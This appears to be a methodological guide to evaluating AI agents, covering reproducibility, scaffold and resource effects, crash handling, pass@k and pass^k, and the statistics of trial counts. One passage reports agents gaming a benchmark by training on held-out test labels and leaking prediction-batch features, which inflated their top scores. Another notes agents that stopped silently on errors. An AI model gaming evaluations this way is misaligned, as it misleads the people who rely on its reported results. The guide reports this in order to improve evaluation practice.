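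The evaluator should use a dated model version if the provider offers one, choose the host explicitly and turn off automatic routing. Saving the model name and host returned with each response also helps. If the weights are public, the evaluator can keep a copy. With a private model, the evaluator can't prove that nothing changed, but running a small fixed set of tasks at the start and end of the evaluation would reveal a large change. If the evaluator alternates trials between the agents being compared, any change affects all of them.

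Every other setting needs an explicit value too, because the defaults can change. Vats and Golev (2026) used OpenRouter's defaults in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* and warn that an exact replication would need the settings and route that applied at the time.

Output limits are easy to overlook. If a reply reaches its limit halfway through a tool call, the scaffold receives an incomplete request and the step fails. Reasoning often counts towards this limit, so raising the reasoning setting may require raising the limit too. *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, a page of results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports limits of 32,000 tokens per reply and 1 million per task, with reasoning at maximum effort.

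Reasoning settings with the same name don't mean the same thing across companies. LiteLLM, the software library Kapoor and colleagues used to call the models, translated "high" into 4,096 reasoning tokens for Anthropic's models. OpenAI does not publish what its settings mean. Two models set to "high" may therefore have very different token allowances, so the evaluator should report the number of reasoning tokens where it is available.

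More reasoning did not reliably improve accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues tested four models at a lower and a higher reasoning setting, in 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. The higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 combinations. Their abstract states that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but the count includes ties, so it doesn't establish this. Most configurations were also run only once, and if the setting made no difference, about half of the combinations would show equal or lower accuracy by chance. The result is better evidence of no consistent benefit than of harm. The models date from 2025 and had small reasoning allowances, so current models at maximum effort may well behave differently.

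### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same answer

Even with every setting fixed, a hosted model can answer the same request in different ways. A model writes one token at a time, scoring each possible next token before one is chosen. The *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the token with the highest score, so identical requests should produce identical text. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why they often produce different text.

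Computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three digits. It rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

A model's scores come from a huge number of such sums. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a *batch*, and its software divides up the sums differently for large and small batches. The same batch always gives the same result, but the batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which the evaluator can neither see nor control. If two possible tokens have almost equal scores, a rounding difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the text may then differ. In one test by Thinking Machines Lab, 1,000 identical requests to a Qwen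 model at temperature 0 produced 80 different texts, which all agreed for the first 102 tokens.

For an agent, that one token might be part of a search term or a file name. The environment then returns a different result, and the two trials diverge further with each step.

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give a slightly different explanation in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, where the order of the sums depends on how the graphics processor schedules its parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab disputes this for ordinary text generation, with convincing evidence. Repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor gave exactly the same result each time, and software that adds in the same order for every batch size made all 1,000 texts identical. However, removing the effect of batch size doesn't guarantee the same results on different hardware. Yuan and colleagues found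 that the number and type of graphics processors also affected accuracy at temperature 0, and that calculating with 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones removed nearly all of the variation.

An evaluator who hosts an open model can use either remedy, but both slow the model down. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, the batch-independent software took 42 seconds to do work that normally took 26. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes a later method, LLM-42, which checks the output and redoes it where necessary, but only for requests that must be repeatable. If the temperature is above 0, the evaluator also needs a fixed random seed. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that a seed controls the random choice of tokens but not the numerical differences.

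Evaluators who use a commercial model usually have none of these controls and must accept some variation between runs. Exact repeatability is more useful for finding bugs than for scoring, because a deterministic agent shows only one of the paths it might have taken.

### Two studies of scaffolds that seem to disagree

To keep the scaffold fixed, the evaluator should record its exact version and turn off automatic updates. The record should also include the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the step limit, the rule for retrying failed calls and how the scaffold shortens long histories.

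The scaffold can greatly affect an agent's results. Kapoor and colleagues compared scaffolds built for a particular benchmark with a general-purpose one. The specialised scaffold did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard and 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified, but the general-purpose one was cheaper in 20 of the 24 comparisons.

Vats and Golev's ICML 2026 workshop paper suggests a much smaller effect on scores. They ran two models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source scaffolds on the same 50 command-line tasks, for a total of 300 trials. The instructions were nearly identical, and every trial had a 15-minute limit.

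| Scaffold | Qwen: pass rate | MiniMax: pass rate | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

For the same model, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points, while tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. With only 50 tasks, the study could easily have missed a real difference in pass rates. The 95% interval for the largest difference is 0 to 18 points.

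The factor of 40 is also uncertain. Goose's total averages about 750 tokens per turn, which is very low for a program that would normally resend its instructions and history each time. Vats and Golev took that total from a different field than they used for the other two scaffolds, and they list differences in token accounting as a possible cause of the gap. Goose may well be much cheaper, but an evaluator should confirm this against the provider's bill.

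In the Terminal-Bench audit that Hugging Face cites, Buchanan and colleagues found a far larger effect on scores. They kept OpenAI's models the same but replaced Codex, the company's own scaffold, with Terminus-2, a plain scaffold from the benchmark's team. Accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell by up to 29.9 points.

Buchanan and colleagues then repeated the trials with up to 32 times as much time. They report that this closed a 20-point gap for GPT 5.4 and reduced a 30-point gap for GPT 5.4 mini to 5 points. Most of the difference had come from speed, since the models could often do the tasks with Terminus-2 but ran out of time.

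Time limits probably explain much of the disagreement between the two studies. Timeouts account for 36 of the 167 failures (22%) in Vats and Golev's breakdown, but more than half of the failures on Terminal-Bench 2.1, and 68% of those in Claude Code. An inefficient scaffold uses more tokens but still finishes when the limit rarely takes effect, while a limit that often takes effect turns some of its passes into failures. Nobody has tested this explanation directly by running both sets of scaffolds on the same tasks with the same limits. The studies also used different models, and OpenAI may have tuned Codex to suit its own models.

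### Choosing a time limit

If a customer is waiting for an answer, speed is part of what the evaluator wants to measure, so the time limit should match how long the customer would wait. A tight limit makes the results misleading if the evaluator only wants to know whether an agent can do the work at all.

Where a resource limit had caused failures, Buchanan and colleagues raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its tests needed. This ensures that a correct solution can finish, but it leaves the model little time to think. The reference script for the refund task runs in seconds, while a model might need several minutes to read the order, check the notes and issue the refund. The evaluator should therefore also run a sample of tasks with a much longer time limit. If the pass rates or the agents' ranking change, the report should include both results.

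A time limit also makes the score depend on the provider's speed. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because the service responds more slowly when it is busy, but Anthropic has not measured this effect. It is often better to limit the agent's tokens or steps and set a time limit generous enough to stop only stuck trials. Some time limit is still necessary because a program that never finishes uses no tokens.

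### Cost per solved task

Vats and Golev's measure charges failed work to the successes. It divides the tokens from all trials, including the failed ones, by the number of tasks solved. The same calculation works with money:

cost per solved task = total cost of all trials / number of trials that passed

In Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 cost $0.76 per trial and passed 73.2%, so each solved task cost about $1.04 ($0.76 / 0.732). With the same scaffold, Claude Opus 4.8 cost $0.88 per trial and passed 70.04%, or about $1.26 per solved task.

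The cost per solved task can make a weak agent look good. An agent that costs $0.05 per trial and passes only the easiest tenth of the tasks costs $0.50 per solved task. That is half as much as GPT-5.5, but the agent leaves nine tenths of the tasks unsolved. The evaluator should always report the pass rate next to the cost.

Reports should give token counts alongside dollar figures because prices change quickly. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. Kapoor and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 on eight benchmarks. It offered one of the best combinations of accuracy and token use on three of them, but one of the best combinations of accuracy and price on only one. Discounts for repeated input also affect costs. Kapoor and colleagues calculated the costs of one coding scaffold, SWE-Agent, at the full price for every token, although the scaffold had reused stored input at a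 lower rate, so its reported costs are too high.

### Memory and processor limits

The computer that runs the environment can also change the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes an experiment the company ran after its scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks had been failing because of container errors, mostly unrelated to the model's ability.

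The cause was how the system enforced each task's memory and processor specification. The host reserves a *guaranteed allocation* for each container and stops the container if it reaches a separate *kill limit*. Anthropic had set both to the specified value, while the leaderboard's hosting service let containers exceed that value temporarily.

Suppose a task specifies 2 GB of memory, and an agent's work normally needs 1.5 GB but briefly needs 2.3 GB while installing a package. If the guarantee and the kill limit are both 2 GB, the host stops the container and the trial fails. If the guarantee is 2 GB but the kill limit is 6 GB, the installation finishes. A container that reaches its processor limit usually only runs more slowly, though this can still cause a timeout.

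Anthropic ran the benchmark with six settings, from strict enforcement of the specification to no limit at all. The Claude model, the scaffold and the tasks stayed the same. These are the results at three of the settings:

| Kill limit | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | No clear difference (p = 0.40) |
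| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Increasing memory to as much as three times the specification prevented crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. With further increases, the score rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6 points. The agents could now succeed with methods that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy tests.

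One task, bn-fit-modify, involves fitting a statistical model. Some AI models begin by installing a large set of data-science packages, which uses up the memory under a tight limit before they write any code. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and need much less memory. The limit therefore partly determines which AI model does better, and the evaluator has to decide whether the test should reward using less memory.

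The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each and found that the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the usual memory. Other Claude models showed the same pattern to different degrees, but Anthropic has not rigorously tested models from other companies. The 6-point gap is between the two most extreme settings, and scores differed by just under 2 points between the more moderate ones. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences of less than 3 points unless the setups are documented and match, which seems reasonable.

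### Calibrating the band between guarantee and limit

Anthropic advises benchmark developers to specify both values for each task and to choose them by experiment. The score at the kill limit should be within noise of the score at the guarantee. An evaluator could do this as follows:

1. Run the reference solution and a few agent trials, record their peak memory, and set the guarantee high enough for normal work.
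2. Run the same agent on the same tasks with kill limits of one, two, three and five times the guarantee.
3. Record the infrastructure errors and the score separately at each setting.
4. Choose a limit at which errors have fallen sharply but the score has not clearly risen.
5. Repeat the comparison with a second model, since models differ in how much memory their usual methods need.

For Terminal-Bench 2.0, this led to a limit of three times the specification, but other benchmarks will need other values. The procedure's weakness is that with few trials, even a large difference is "within noise", so an evaluator who runs a small test could approve almost any limit. It is better to decide beforehand on the largest acceptable difference, such as 2 points, and run enough trials to detect it.

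Any later change to these values creates a different test. Terminal-Bench 4.0 changed the agents' resources and requires new trials as a result.

### Deciding what happens when a trial crashes

Some trials will crash even with good limits. The evaluator can run them again, leave them out or count them as failures, and this choice can change which agent scores highest.

Suppose agent A attempts 200 trials, of which 120 pass, 60 fail and 20 crash. Agent B attempts the same 200 trials without crashing and passes 128, a score of 64%. When the evaluator reruns A's crashed trials, 4 of the 20 pass.

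| Rule for crashed trials | Agent A | Agent B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 120/200 (60.0%) | 128/200 (64.0%) | B |
| Leave out | 120/180 (66.7%) | 128/200 (64.0%) | A |
| Run again | 124/200 (62.0%) | 128/200 (64.0%) | B |

Leaving out the crashed trials favours A because it removes mostly hard tasks from A's score, as disqualifying trials can. Anthropic's experiment suggests this is realistic, since most of its crashed trials would have failed anyway. Counting crashes as failures slightly understates A's ability. If A didn't cause the crashes, rerunning those trials gives the fairest estimate.

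Published scores are now high enough for a few crashes to matter. The *LemonHarness Technical Report* (2026) states that GPT-5.5, in a specially built scaffold, solved 245 of 267 trials (91.76%) over three runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Six trials raised exceptions. The solved and failed trials add up to 267, so the exceptions were presumably counted as failures. Excluding them would raise the score to 93.9%.

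The rule should depend on what caused the crash. For the refund task, it might be:

> Evaluators should rerun a trial in a fresh environment, up to three times, if the environment does not start, the host fails or the model provider returns an error that stops the trial. If the third rerun also fails for one of these reasons, they should count the trial as failed and report it separately. They should also count a trial as failed if the agent exceeds the published memory, time or token limit.

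Rerunning every trial that reaches the memory limit can make an agent seem more reliable than it is. For example, if an agent chooses a method that needs too much memory in half of its trials, only the trials with a lighter method would remain after the reruns.

The evaluator also has to find crashes that look like ordinary failures. Kapoor and colleagues report that some agents reached a provider's rate limit and stopped without retrying or reporting the error, so the harness marked their answers as wrong. On three of the benchmarks, a model reviewing the transcripts found a crashed browser, a missing package or a similar obstacle in roughly 40% of the failed tasks. Some agents succeeded despite such obstacles, so the obstacles may not have caused all of those failures. Searching the transcripts of both passing and failing trials for error messages shows how common the problem is.

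### One common scaffold or the best one for each model

When comparing models, an evaluator can put them all in the same scaffold or give each one the scaffold that suits it best. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard includes both kinds of results.

| Model | Terminus 2 (common scaffold) | The company's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% (Codex CLI) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% (Claude Code) |

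Fable 5 is 2.2 points ahead in the common scaffold, and GPT-5.5 is 0.3 points ahead when each model runs in its own company's scaffold. Each score has a margin of error of about 2 points, so neither gap establishes a winner. The scaffold matters more here than the choice between these two models. GPT-5.5 scored over 13 points more with LemonHarness than with Terminus 2.

Testing models in the same scaffold shows which does better with the same tools and instructions. This is useful to developers choosing a model for an existing product and to researchers tracking how models improve. But a scaffold doesn't suit every model equally well. In Kapoor and colleagues' tests on live websites, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use scaffold and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. The choice of scaffold may therefore determine which model scores highest, and testing all the models again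 in a second scaffold would show whether it has.

Giving each model its best scaffold shows what people can achieve with it today. This suits someone buying a finished agent, or a safety team that needs to know the most a model could do. The comparison is fair only if every model gets a similar amount of tuning. Marie warns that a company may run its new model in the latest scaffold at the highest reasoning setting, then compare it with older or lower-effort results for competitors' models.

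The online shop already has a scaffold that connects to its orders and refunds, so it should test each candidate model in that scaffold with the same limits. If it is considering replacing the whole system, it should test each product as sold and compare cost per solved task as well as pass rate.

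## How many trials to run and how to report the uncertainty

Suppose the shop has 100 tasks, including the refund task, and its agent passes 57 of them in one run. Someone adds a sentence to the system prompt, and the agent passes 61 in the next run. The new sentence may have helped, or the agent may have been lucky. Results can vary widely even from an identical starting state, as in the three SaaS-Bench trials that scored between 0 and 0.679. The shop can't interpret the four extra passes until it knows how much the score varies when nothing has changed.

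### Pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

For each task, the agent has some chance *p* of passing in a single trial. *pass@1* is the average of *p* over all tasks and is what people usually mean by an agent's score. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of *k* trials passes, and *pass^k* is the chance that all *k* pass, both averaged over the tasks. For a single task with independent trials, *pass@k* equals 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ and *pass^k* equals *p*ᵏ.

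The evaluator doesn't know *p* and has to estimate both measures from *n* trials, of which *c* passed:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* trials from *n*. Suppose the agent passes the refund task in 7 of 10 trials and *k* is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten trials. One choice contains only failures, so pass@3 is 119/120, or 99.2%. Thirty-five contain only passes, so pass^3 is 35/120, or 29.2%. Putting the observed rate of 0.7 into *p*³ would give 34.3%. This method gives estimates that are too high on average, because an observed rate above the true rate raises the cube more than an equally large error below it lowers the cube.

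The evaluator makes this calculation for each task and then averages the results. The order matters, as the shop's 100 tasks can show. Suppose the true chances are these:

| Tasks | One trial passes | At least one of five passes | All five pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy tasks | 95% | 100.0% | 77.4% |
| 30 middling tasks | 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% |
| 30 hard tasks | 5% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
| All 100 | 54.5% | 75.8% | 31.9% |

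Raising the average score to the fifth power gives 0.545⁵, or 4.8%, far below the true pass^5 of 31.9%. This calculation would be right only if every task had a 54.5% chance of passing. Here, almost all of the consistent passes come from the 40 easy tasks.

Anthropic illustrates pass^k with an agent that passes 75% of trials and therefore passes three in a row about 42% of the time. This calculation is correct for a single task. If 75% is an average over many tasks, pass^3 could be anything from 42% to 75%. It reaches 75% when the agent always passes three quarters of the tasks and never passes the rest.

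Real agents fall between two extremes: getting the same result every time they attempt a task, and having the same chance of success on every task. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open-weight models with two scaffolds on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, running each combination ten times at each of two temperatures, for 60,000 trials in total. One model, DeepSWE-preview, had a pass@1 of 34.4% with the scaffold used in its training. Its pass@5 (at least one success in five trials) was 52.9%, and its pass^5 (success in all five) was 15.5%. With the same pass@1, pass^5 would be 34.4% at the first extreme and 0.5% at the second.

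### Two sources of error in a score

A score could have come out differently for two reasons. The agent might have done better or worse on the same tasks, and the evaluator might have written different tasks. With *N* tasks, *K* independent trials of each, and a chance *p*ᵢ of passing task *i*, the variance of the average score is

Var(pᵢ)/N + E[pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]/(NK)

where E means the average over tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives this split for language model tests in general. The first term reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty. The second reflects luck within tasks, which is greatest when a task passes half the time and zero when it always passes or always fails. The square root of the variance is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one.

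For the shop's tasks, Var(pᵢ) is 0.140 and the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.108. The shop needs only the second term if it cares only about these 100 tasks, but it needs both if the tasks represent a wider class of complaints.

| What the score describes | Standard error, one trial per task | Five trials per task | Unlimited trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 100 tasks | 3.3 points | 1.5 points | 0 |
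| All similar work | 5.0 points | 4.0 points | 3.7 points |

Running more trials greatly reduces the standard error in the first row but barely changes it in the second, where only adding tasks would bring it below 3.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so with five trials the score is 54.5% ± 2.9 points for these tasks and ± 7.9 points for similar tasks.

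NIST's *New Report*, an announcement from the US standards agency, calls the two quantities *benchmark accuracy* and *generalized accuracy*, and notes that two models can differ significantly on the first but not the second. A shop needs benchmark accuracy to check whether last month's known failures are fixed, and generalized accuracy to predict how the agent will handle next month's complaints. But the formula treats the tasks as a random sample of those complaints. If the shop built its set from past failures, the score is probably too low as a forecast, and the standard error doesn't account for that bias.

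Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, criticises the confidence intervals in the Terminal-Bench paper because they include only the variation between runs. The intervals are reasonable for someone interested in those particular tasks, but too narrow for most readers, who take the score as a measure of command-line skill.

Another common mistake is to treat all the trials as independent. The shop has 500 trials of 100 tasks, and the usual formula for 500 independent results gives a standard error of 2.2 points. That is too large for the agent's success rate on these particular tasks, where the standard error is 1.5 points, and too small for its success rate on similar work, where it is 4.0 points. To get the 4.0 figure, the evaluator averages the trials of each task, then divides the standard deviation of the 100 averages by √100.

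Tasks can also come in related groups. If the shop writes five versions of each of 20 complaints, an agent that misunderstands one complaint may fail all five versions. The *clustered* standard error accounts for this by treating each group as the sampled unit. Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage.

To estimate the variation within tasks, the evaluator should use the results for each task and not just the total score of each run. In Wang's simulation of 100 tasks with five trials each, estimates based on the five run totals had about 500 times the variance of estimates based on the task results. With *K* trials, the observed average of p(1 − p) is slightly low, and multiplying it by K/(K − 1) corrects this. With only one trial per task, the evaluator can't separate the two terms but can still calculate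 their sum, which is score × (1 − score) / *N*.

### How much scores move between identical runs

In the experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues, the lowest and highest scores from ten runs of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and temperature. The standard deviation between runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. The standard deviation is better for comparing studies because the gap between the lowest and highest scores tends to widen with more runs.

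The transcripts usually diverged within the first 1% of their length. In one Django task at temperature 0, two trials of the same agent began with 93 identical tokens. One then continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first looked inside a single file and put its code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole folder and passed.

Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the scores steadier. It also changed what the evaluation measured, since DeepSWE-preview's average with one scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, for a reason that applies even when the average stays the same. Suppose a model answers one true-or-false question correctly 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At temperature 0, it always gets the first right and the second wrong. Its answers to each question no longer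 vary, but its scores on the two questions are further apart, and repeating the test can't average out that difference.

Smaller task sets give less stable scores. In *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) tested one unchanged agent ten times on 20 games from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. The benchmark gives a score out of 100 that rewards completing levels in few moves. The agent's ten overall scores ranged from 43.4 to 55.4, with a mean of 48.5 and a standard deviation of 4.0. Its scores on individual games varied much more, with a median standard deviation of 18.8. Dividing 18.8 by √20 gives 4.2, so the spread in the overall score is about what independent random variation in each game would produce.

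The agent's original score in the study was 53.6, the second highest of the ten. A developer who had seen only that score, made a harmless change and then got a typical 48.5 would probably have blamed the change. Lehmann and Vahdati studied only one agent and picked it after seeing its results, so 4.0 is only a rough guide to the scale of the problem and may differ for other agents on the benchmark. All these figures come from fixed settings, and differences in memory or processor limits would add to the variation.

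### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

Suppose the shop considers a rival agent that passes the easy tasks 95% of the time, the medium ones 65% and the hard ones 10%. Its average is 60.5%, six points higher than the current agent's. Because both agents attempted the same tasks, the shop can use a *paired comparison* instead of calculating a standard error for each score and combining them, as it would have to if the tasks were different.

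For each task, the shop subtracts the current agent's pass rate from the rival's. If the rival passed the refund task in five trials out of five and the current agent passed it in four, the difference is 0.2. The average of the 100 differences is the rival's lead. The standard deviation of the differences, divided by √100, is the standard error of that lead.

| Standard error of the six-point difference | One trial per task | Five trials per task |
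|---|---|---|
| Treating the scores as unrelated | 7.0 points | 5.6 points |
| Pairing by task | 4.8 points | 2.2 points |

With five trials per task, the 95% interval for the rival's lead runs from −4.9 to 16.9 points without pairing, and from 1.7 to 10.3 when the two agents' scores are paired by task. Pairing therefore turns an inconclusive result into fairly clear evidence that the rival is ahead. It works because the same tasks are hard for both agents, so an unusually hard set lowers both scores and leaves the difference almost unchanged. The benefit would be smaller if the rival tended to pass the tasks the current agent fails and fail the ones the current agent passes.

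Wang gives similar figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. With one answer per exercise and no pairing, the smallest detectable difference is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over repeated answers reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Extra trials help more when comparing two agents on the same tasks than when estimating how well one agent handles a wider class of work. Most of the error in a single agent's estimate comes from differences in difficulty between tasks, so more trials of each task help little. In a paired comparison those differences mostly cancel, and extra trials reduce the random variation that remains. Wang found this pattern in most of the tests he examined.

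A reader who has only two published scores can use Wang's rule of thumb. With one trial per task, the paired standard error of the difference is about the same as the standard error of one score, √(p(1 − p)/N), where *p* is that score and *N* is the number of tasks. For 100 tasks and scores near 50%, this is 5 points, so two agents need to be about 10 points apart before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. For the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, it is 2.2 points, so the gap needs to be more than 4 points. The four extra passes after the shop changed its prompt could therefore easily be due to chance.

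Leaderboards often rank agents on small gaps. Terminal-Bench 2.0 runs each agent at least five times on 89 tasks. When its leaderboard had 26 agents, 24 of the 25 pairs of adjacent agents did not differ significantly once the calculation allowed for the choice of tasks. Ranks 5 to 13 covered only five points, from 67% to 62%. Most agents were fairly consistent on repeated attempts at the same task, so the uncertainty came mainly from having too few tasks. The leaderboard could still separate agents with widely different scores, and 77% of the 325 possible pairs differed significantly.

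With 325 comparisons, about 16 would look significant at the usual 5% level even if all the agents were equally good. Standard corrections require stronger evidence for each comparison as the number of comparisons grows. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, applies such a correction to every pair, including pairs the user might have preferred to leave out. It also calculates clustered standard errors and the number of tasks needed.

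### A study with 52 trials per agent

Many teams care about one recurring job and don't have a benchmark of 500 tasks. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) studies one such job. The agent receives a working program that predicts which US flights will leave at least 15 minutes late, and has up to 40 experiments to improve it. The score is the chance that the finished program ranks a random late flight above a random punctual one, measured on a million flights the agent never sees. The starting program scores 0.7148.

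In the main part of the study, each of three scaffolds was paired with two models, and each of the six pairings had 52 trials. After Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka excluded trials that broke the rules, the pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095. The standard deviation between trials of the same pairing was typically 0.0107, so a single trial's score depended more on chance than on the choice of scaffold and model.

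They then calculated how often a comparison with only three trials per scaffold would favor the weaker of two scaffolds on the same model. This happened in 28 to 44% of all possible draws, compared with 50% for a coin flip. Reliably detecting the largest differences they observed between scaffolds on one model would take roughly 39 to 113 trials of each scaffold.

The study could detect larger effects. Replacing one of the models with a bigger one from the same family raised the average score by 0.0091, about seven standard errors from zero. Even so, a team that tried each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time. The number of trials needed depends on the score differences in this one task, which has a continuous score, so the trial counts don't transfer directly to other tasks. But a team that picks a product after trying each candidate three times on its own work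 also risks choosing the worse one.

### Choosing the number of trials

The evaluator should first choose the smallest difference that would change a decision. If the shop would switch to the rival only for an improvement of at least six points, it doesn't need to detect a one-point improvement.

The number of tasks needed then follows from Miller's formula. For a test that wrongly reports a difference 5% of the time when there is none, and finds a real difference of size *δ* 80% of the time, it is

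N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [Var(dᵢ) + (σ²_A + σ²_B)/K] / δ²

Here *d*ᵢ is the true difference between the agents on task *i*, and σ²_A and σ²_B are each agent's average of p(1 − p). The evaluator can estimate all three from a pilot with a few trials per task. For the shop's two agents, the values are 0.004, 0.108 and 0.114.

The shop already has its 100 tasks, so it solves for *K*, the number of trials per task. If Var(dᵢ) stays the same, it needs six trials per task to detect a difference of six points and 30 to detect a difference of three. However many trials it runs, it can't reliably detect a difference smaller than about 1.7 points, because the choice of tasks alone contributes that much uncertainty. For a fixed total number of trials, adding new tasks always reduces the error at least as much as repeating existing ones. Evaluators repeat tasks because a good task takes much longer to write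 than to run.

Bjarnason and colleagues use a simpler formula that accounts only for variation between runs, so it applies only to a fixed set of tasks. With a run-to-run standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point difference and 36 to detect a 1-point difference. For two agents on SWE-bench Verified, that is 9,000 and 36,000 trials. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs needed, as does doubling the standard deviation. With the lowest standard deviation they measured, 0.7 points, an agent would need only 8 runs to detect a 1-point difference.

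For a single task with a continuous score, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use 16 × (standard deviation / difference)² trials per agent, which is the same formula with the constants rounded.

The shop should fix the number of trials before it starts. If it checks the results after every run and stops as soon as the rival is significantly ahead, it has many opportunities to mistake a chance lead for a real one, and the error rate rises above 5%. If it can't run enough trials to detect the difference it cares about, it is better to report that than to name a winner.

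### When one success is enough

pass@k suits work in which someone can make several attempts, recognise a good one and discard the rest at little cost. A developer might ask an agent for five versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. It also suits a safety team that wants to know whether an agent can do something dangerous at all.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, makes agents look better than they are in most situations. Brooker (2026) points out that a 20-sided die has a 5% chance of landing on any given number, but a pass@25 of 72% and a pass@100 of 99.4%. He thinks users don't forgive nine failures just because the tenth attempt worked. He accepts the measure where tasks are simple, success can be checked reliably and no person is involved.

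When an evaluator calculates pass@k, the benchmark's grader identifies the successful trial, but a user at work rarely has such a reliable check. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka therefore measured a policy that a team could follow without one. The policy discards attempts that broke the rules and keeps the program that does best on a set of labelled flights, which the agents also had for testing their programs. The median score on the hidden flights rose by 0.0081 with three attempts and by 0.0136 with ten. Most of the benefit was protection from a bad attempt, since ten attempts improved the worst outcomes about three times as much as the best ones. Three attempts can therefore be worth running, even though they are too few to show which agent is better.

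Trials that broke the rules had to be discarded first, because a rare violation can determine a best-of-k score even when it has little effect on an average. Ten of the 312 trials broke the rules. In five, the agent trained its program on labelled flights meant only for testing, and in the other five, the program calculated features from the batch of flights it was supposed to predict. These ten trials included the seven highest scores in the study. Removing all ten lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695 but hardly changed the spread between the pairings' averages. A team that drew ten trials at random from the whole study and kept the highest score would choose one of those seven about 20% of the time.

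### When the agent has to succeed every time

Consistency matters when an agent's action takes effect before anyone reviews it. If an agent issues refunds, for example, the shop can't run it five times and keep the best result. In 2024, tau-bench introduced pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all k trials of a task, to measure consistency on customer-service tasks like this. GPT-4o passed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%.

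pass^k isn't a forecast of how many customers will be unhappy. If every failed refund costs the shop the same amount, the total cost depends only on pass@1. Consistency shows whether the failures fall in predictable places. An agent that always passes 55 of the 100 tasks and always fails the other 45 has the same pass@1 as one that passes every task 55% of the time. The shop could let the first agent handle the 55 kinds of complaint it can do and send the others to staff. It couldn't trust the second agent with any of them.

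Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton measured this property for 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). They used the 165 tasks of GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files, and the 26 airline tasks from tau-bench that remained after a check for errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature 0 where the model allowed it. They defined *outcome consistency* as the average of (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where *p* is the share of trials that passed. A task scores 1 if all five trials have the same result, and close to 0 if they split three to two.

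Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents that could solve a task often failed to do so again. Rabanser and colleagues also calculated an overall reliability score, which combines consistency with how well an agent handles faults and rewording and how well its stated confidence predicts its success. This score improved only slightly over 24 months, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gains were moderate on tau-bench and almost absent on GAIA.

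Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to solve a problem. The consistency measure may also explain part of the result. An agent that fails a task five times out of five gets a perfect consistency score on it, so a weak agent can look very consistent. The pass^k metric avoids this by counting only consistent success, but it rises with accuracy and so can't measure consistency separately. Reporting both measures would make the claim easier to judge. The study also covers only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and the leading companies have released stronger models since.

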